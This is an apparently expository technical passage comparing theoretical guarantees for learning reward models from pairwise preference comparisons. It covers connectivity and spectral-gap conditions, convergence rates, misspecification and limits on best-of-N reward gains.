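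Four datasets are too few to establish this. If accuracy were unrelated to connectivity, the two orderings would still agree at least this well about one time in five. With margin as a second explanation, one could fit almost any order of four results. The theorem combines margin and connectivity as the squared margin times λ. SHP scores slightly higher than UltraFeedback on that measure, but its accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

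Both measurements are also hard to interpret. The margins come from the learned rewards, not the true ones. An average margin near 10 corresponds to a preference probability above 99.99%, far more certain than human labels usually are. The embeddings have 4,096 features, so 10,000 comparisons are only 2.4 times the number of weights. At that ratio, a linear reward can come close to fitting even random labels by making its gaps very large. The margins may therefore depend mostly on how long training ran.

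The estimated connectivity of UltraFeedback is 0.0009, although it should be close to 1 because the training and test pairs come from the same source. The estimate is a minimum over 4,096 dimensions, so sampling noise and rare features that happen to vary more in the test pairs can lower it. Details of the calculation may also contribute. The estimates can be used at most to rank datasets within this experiment. They are too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, because with reward gaps of 10, the factor 1/(λc) is about 25 million even for UltraFeedback.

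The single test set favors UltraFeedback by construction, and a test on safety prompts might favor HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. Each dataset's training labels come from its own labelers, but the test labels come from the Skywork model, so a dataset can do badly because its labelers disagree with that model. Connectivity doesn't measure this disagreement because it doesn't depend on the labels.

In their later experiments on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues removed this last difficulty by using the same Skywork model to choose the preferred training responses and to label the test pairs. Connectivity again fell as N grew, but unlike in their simulation, a small N never overtook a large one, even with the most data. They suggest that connectivity may matter less when the test pairs are not spread evenly over all responses.

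## Parametric and non-parametric guarantees compared on the same data

A guarantee for a neural network assumes less about the reward than one for a linear model, but it requires far more comparisons. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues left open how to prove that the error for nonlinear rewards goes to zero. Later theorems prove this for neural networks, but with error that shrinks much more slowly than for linear rewards. The table omits constants and logarithms. In it, d is the number of items, features or embedding dimensions, and β is the smoothness of the reward.

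| Theorem | What it estimates | Assumption on the reward | Condition on the pairs | Error it bounds | Rate | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | d item scores | Bounded scores | Connected graph | Squared, weighted by the data | d/n | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | d weights | Linear in known features | None | Squared, weighted by the data | d/n | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | A function of the embedding | Smoothness β | None | Truncated KL risk on pairs like the data | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | Not for comparisons |
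| Luo and colleagues | K functions of the prompt | Smoothness β | Spectral gap above a constant | Squared, over all K responses | n^(−β/(2β+d)) | No |
| *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* | A function from any chosen class | The class contains it | Positive connectivity | Squared, in the gaps of test pairs | 1/√n at best | No |

The first three theorems need little or no coverage because they measure error on pairs like those in the data. The last two measure error on other responses, so poor coverage makes their bounds larger. Luo and colleagues call their rate optimal in the sense that their choice of network size balances the two terms of their own upper bound.

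### The cost of halving the squared error

If the squared error falls as n^(−a), halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many comparisons. The next table gives this factor for β = 2, assuming good coverage. It also gives the value of each rate at 169,000 comparisons, the size of HH-RLHF, with all constants set to 1.

| Guarantee | Extra data, d = 10 | Extra data, d = 4,096 | Rate at 169,000, d = 10 | Rate at 169,000, d = 4,096 |
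|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item scores or linear rewards | 2 times | 2 times | 0.00006 | 0.024 |
| Connectivity bound, linear class | 4 times | 4 times | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Minimax rate for smooth regression | 11 times | 4 × 10³⁰⁸ times | 0.03 | 0.988 |
| Luo and colleagues | 128 times | 10⁶¹⁷ times | 0.18 | 0.994 |

For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the last two guarantees are almost uninformative. Going from a single comparison to the 26 million used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 lowers the minimax rate by 1.7% and that of Luo and colleagues by 0.8%. Halving the regret bound takes even more data, because without a margin condition each figure for extra data must be squared.

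The connectivity bound has a slower rate than the linear theorem but gives a smaller value for 4,096 features, because it can depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a Rademacher complexity of W/√n for a linear class, where W depends on limits on the weights and embeddings, not on the number of features, d. With constants of 1, the linear theorem's d/n is smaller than W/√n only when n exceeds d². For 4,096 features, that is about 17 million comparisons, or 100 times the size of HH-RLHF.

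### Slow and fast rates

The connectivity bound and the theorem of Luo and colleagues give slow convergence rates because their proofs bound the noise for every function in the class by the noise for the worst one. A localized analysis instead uses the smaller noise for functions close to the truth.

Suppose judges compare two equally good responses 10,000 times, and the candidate values for the reward gap run from −2 to 2. The expected log-likelihood per comparison is about t²/8 lower for a candidate gap of t than for the true gap of 0. Chance shifts this difference by about t/200, which is 0.01 for the most extreme candidate. A uniform bound allows for noise of 0.01 at every candidate, so it can rule out only gaps with t²/8 above 0.01, which means gaps larger than 0.28. A localized analysis allows only for each candidate's own noise of t/200, so it rules out every gap larger than 0.04.

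The squared error is therefore at most 0.08 under the uniform bound and 0.0016 under the localized one. Quadrupling the data to 40,000 comparisons halves the first limit to 0.04 and cuts the second to a quarter, 0.0004.

Zhu and colleagues' proof is localized because the noise is multiplied by the size of the error, so one factor of the error cancels. Sun and colleagues' proof is also localized, because a capped log-likelihood ratio varies little when its average is small. The slow rates come from the method of proof, and nothing suggests that comparison data require them. In 2026, Luo, Fang and colleagues doubled the exponent with a sharper proof for a model that combines a network with item scores.

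Sun and colleagues' theorem therefore belongs in the row for the minimax rate, where halving the bound takes 11 times as much data for d = 10. But it bounds the KL risk, which only loosely limits the error in the reward gap when one response is far better than the other. If training also kept the fitted rewards within fixed limits, the average squared error in the reward gap on pairs like those in the data would fall at the same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with those limits.

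### Whether low intrinsic dimension helps

An embedding with 4,096 numbers may vary in far fewer directions. Zhu and colleagues say that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface inside the larger space, but they do not measure its dimension. If that dimension is k and the theorems hold with k in place of d, then for β = 2, halving the squared error takes 2^(1+k/4) times as much data at the minimax rate and 2^(2+k/2) times as much under Luo and colleagues.

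| Intrinsic dimension k | Minimax rate | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 10 | 11 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 40 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times |

Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes these rates usable only if k is about ten or less. The theorem of Luo and colleagues would also need a new proof, because it assumes that prompts have a probability density over the full d-dimensional space, which rules out prompts confined to a surface inside it. For β = 2, their bound also contains the factor d³, which is 69 billion when d = 4,096 and would remain if k replaced d only in the exponent.

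Greater smoothness could also help, since the exponent depends only on the ratio β/d. With 4,096 dimensions, however, the reward would need a smoothness of about 819 to bring the increase in data needed to halve the error back to a factor of 11.

For linear rewards, low dimension helps without any new theorem. The proof of Zhu and colleagues bounds the squared noise by a multiple of

(1/n) Σ μ_j/(μ_j + λ),

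where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix S and λ is the small constant in their lemma. The paper then replaces this sum with its largest possible value, d. But a direction in which the compared responses barely differ has a small μ_j and adds almost nothing. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/j² and λ is 0.0001, the sum over 4,096 features is only 154. With 169,000 comparisons and other constants of 1, the bound on the squared error falls from 0.024 to 0.001, including the lemma's extra term λB². The developer doesn't need to know which directions matter or change the estimate.

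### When a wrong linear model is better

A linear model is biased if the true reward is not linear. Let a be the root-mean-square error of the best linear reward on the compared pairs. With constants of 1, the squared error is about a² + d/n for the linear fit and n^(−2/7) for a smooth fit with β = 2 and d = 10. The linear model is better until n reaches about 4,200 for a = 0.3, 77,000 for a = 0.2 and 10 million for a = 0.1. A bias of 0.2 turns an even match into a predicted 55% preference, so a noticeably wrong linear model can still be the better choice for a dataset of ordinary size.

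These thresholds probably favor the linear model too much, because the minimax rate describes the error for the smooth reward that is hardest to learn. On the tennis data of Luo, Fang and colleagues, the same formulas would favor linear effects unless their bias was very large, but the model with a network predicted slightly more winners.

A wrong class of rewards can also slow down estimation within the class. When the class does not contain the true reward, one extra term in the bound of *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* is proportional to

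(ε/c)²/λ,

where ε is the root-mean-square error in the preference probabilities of the best reward in the class, c is the smallest possible p(1 − p), and λ is now the connectivity degree. For rewards between −1 and 1, c is 0.105, so an ε of 0.05 already gives 0.23/λ. In their later paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues prove a lemma that makes this term unnecessary for convex classes, which contain every weighted average of their members. Linear rewards with a limit on the length of the weights form such a class, but networks of a fixed size generally do not.

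The distance between the best reward in the class and the true one remains, and it can be much larger on new responses than on the compared pairs. Suppose the true reward of an answer x pages long is 2x − x², which peaks at one page, and judges compare only answers of up to one page. The best linear fit is approximately x, and its root-mean-square error on the reward gaps between compared answers is only 0.11. A policy that maximizes this fit over answers of up to three pages picks the longest, which has a true reward of −3, compared with 1 for the best answer.

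The connectivity degree can fail to reflect a lack of coverage when the reward class is small. If the class here contains only linear rewards, comparisons of short answers determine the slope, so the degree does not reflect the missing comparisons of longer answers. For the class of all smooth rewards, it would be zero, because two smooth functions can agree on answers up to one page long and differ on longer ones.

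*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret that includes misspecification, for a learner that observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. If the class comes within some distance of the true reward everywhere, misspecification adds a term on the order of that distance to the bound, and poor coverage does not multiply that term. In the page-length example, the linear fit is 6 too high at three pages, so it is not uniformly accurate in this sense.

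### Why the greedy policy fails in one theorem and works in another

The greedy policy picks the top-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which this policy fails no matter how many comparisons are collected, while Luo and colleagues prove that its regret goes to zero. The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about coverage.

In the example, only the single comparison of responses 2 and 3 tests the first weight, and no comparison includes response 4, the best one. The spectral gap is therefore zero, so the example violates the assumption of Luo and colleagues. The connectivity degree also reflects the problem. It is 4/n for linear rewards and a test distribution uniform over the four responses. Dividing 1/√n by the connectivity degree gives √n/4, so the bound on the squared error grows with the amount of data.

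A developer can fix the problem in this example by giving a constant share of the comparisons to responses 2 and 3. With a 10% share, the connectivity degree stays at 0.4 as n grows. The greedy policy picks one of the two bad responses if the estimated first weight is positive. The chance of this is about 3% with 100 comparisons in total and less than one in a million with 1,000.

The spectral gap is still zero after this change because no comparison includes response 4. The condition of Luo and colleagues is therefore stronger than a linear reward requires. However, their networks have a separate output for each response and no shared features from which to infer the reward of response 4.

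### A limit on what a finite number of comparisons can achieve

The bounds so far describe particular estimators or the error in the rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much reward any policy can gain from n comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the developer chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards. Let D be the limit on the policy's KL divergence from a base policy that ignores rewards. Then every policy satisfies

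gain in average reward ≤ σ √(2 min{D, ln(1 + 2pn)}).

The paper calls this an upper bound because it limits the gain. It works like a lower bound on regret, since no estimator, penalty or pessimistic rule can do better in this model.

The limit involving n comes from counting the responses compared. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The limit would apply even if judges gave exact scores and the developer knew the reward of every compared response, because the best of N independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

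With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is 4.2σ if D is large enough, and doubling the data raises it only to 4.3σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting D grow like ln(pn), which is about 8 here. Picking the best of 8,192 responses gives the same divergence. A smaller D misses possible gains, while a larger one risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

They also show how to get within a constant factor of the limit. The developer selects about √(2n) responses, compares every pair once, and ranks the responses by their share of wins. When p√(2n) and D are both very large, the gain is at least the limit divided by about √2. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, the developer can compare 774 responses, but only about eight of them suit a given prompt, and the best of eight is 1.4σ above average.

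The part of the limit that depends on n relies heavily on the rewards being independent. Suppose the reward is linear in ten features and 10,000 comparisons determine it almost exactly. A developer who scores a billion new responses and picks the best one gains about 6.1σ, while the formula with p = 1 would allow only 4.5σ. The features make comparisons informative about responses that nobody has compared, which the independence assumption rules out. The other part, σ√(2D), holds for every method without this assumption, as long as the rewards of the base policy's responses are normally distributed.

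Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They measured the highest average gain from picking the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n.

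The experiments support very slow growth more strongly than they support this particular formula. For the smallest model, the difference between √(ln n) and ln n was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln n fitted slightly better. None of the four curves levels off as n grows, although regret bounds that shrink like a power of n would suggest that they should. The experiments also used the labeling model's scores to find the best number of responses to choose from, which a developer with only comparisons could not do.

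The theory also doesn't explain why the gain grew in these experiments, where each training response appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, the winner of a noiseless comparison would be 0.56σ above average, so no policy could gain more than that, however many such pairs it had. Any growth beyond that must come from what the reward models learned about the text, which is what the linear and smooth theories describe.
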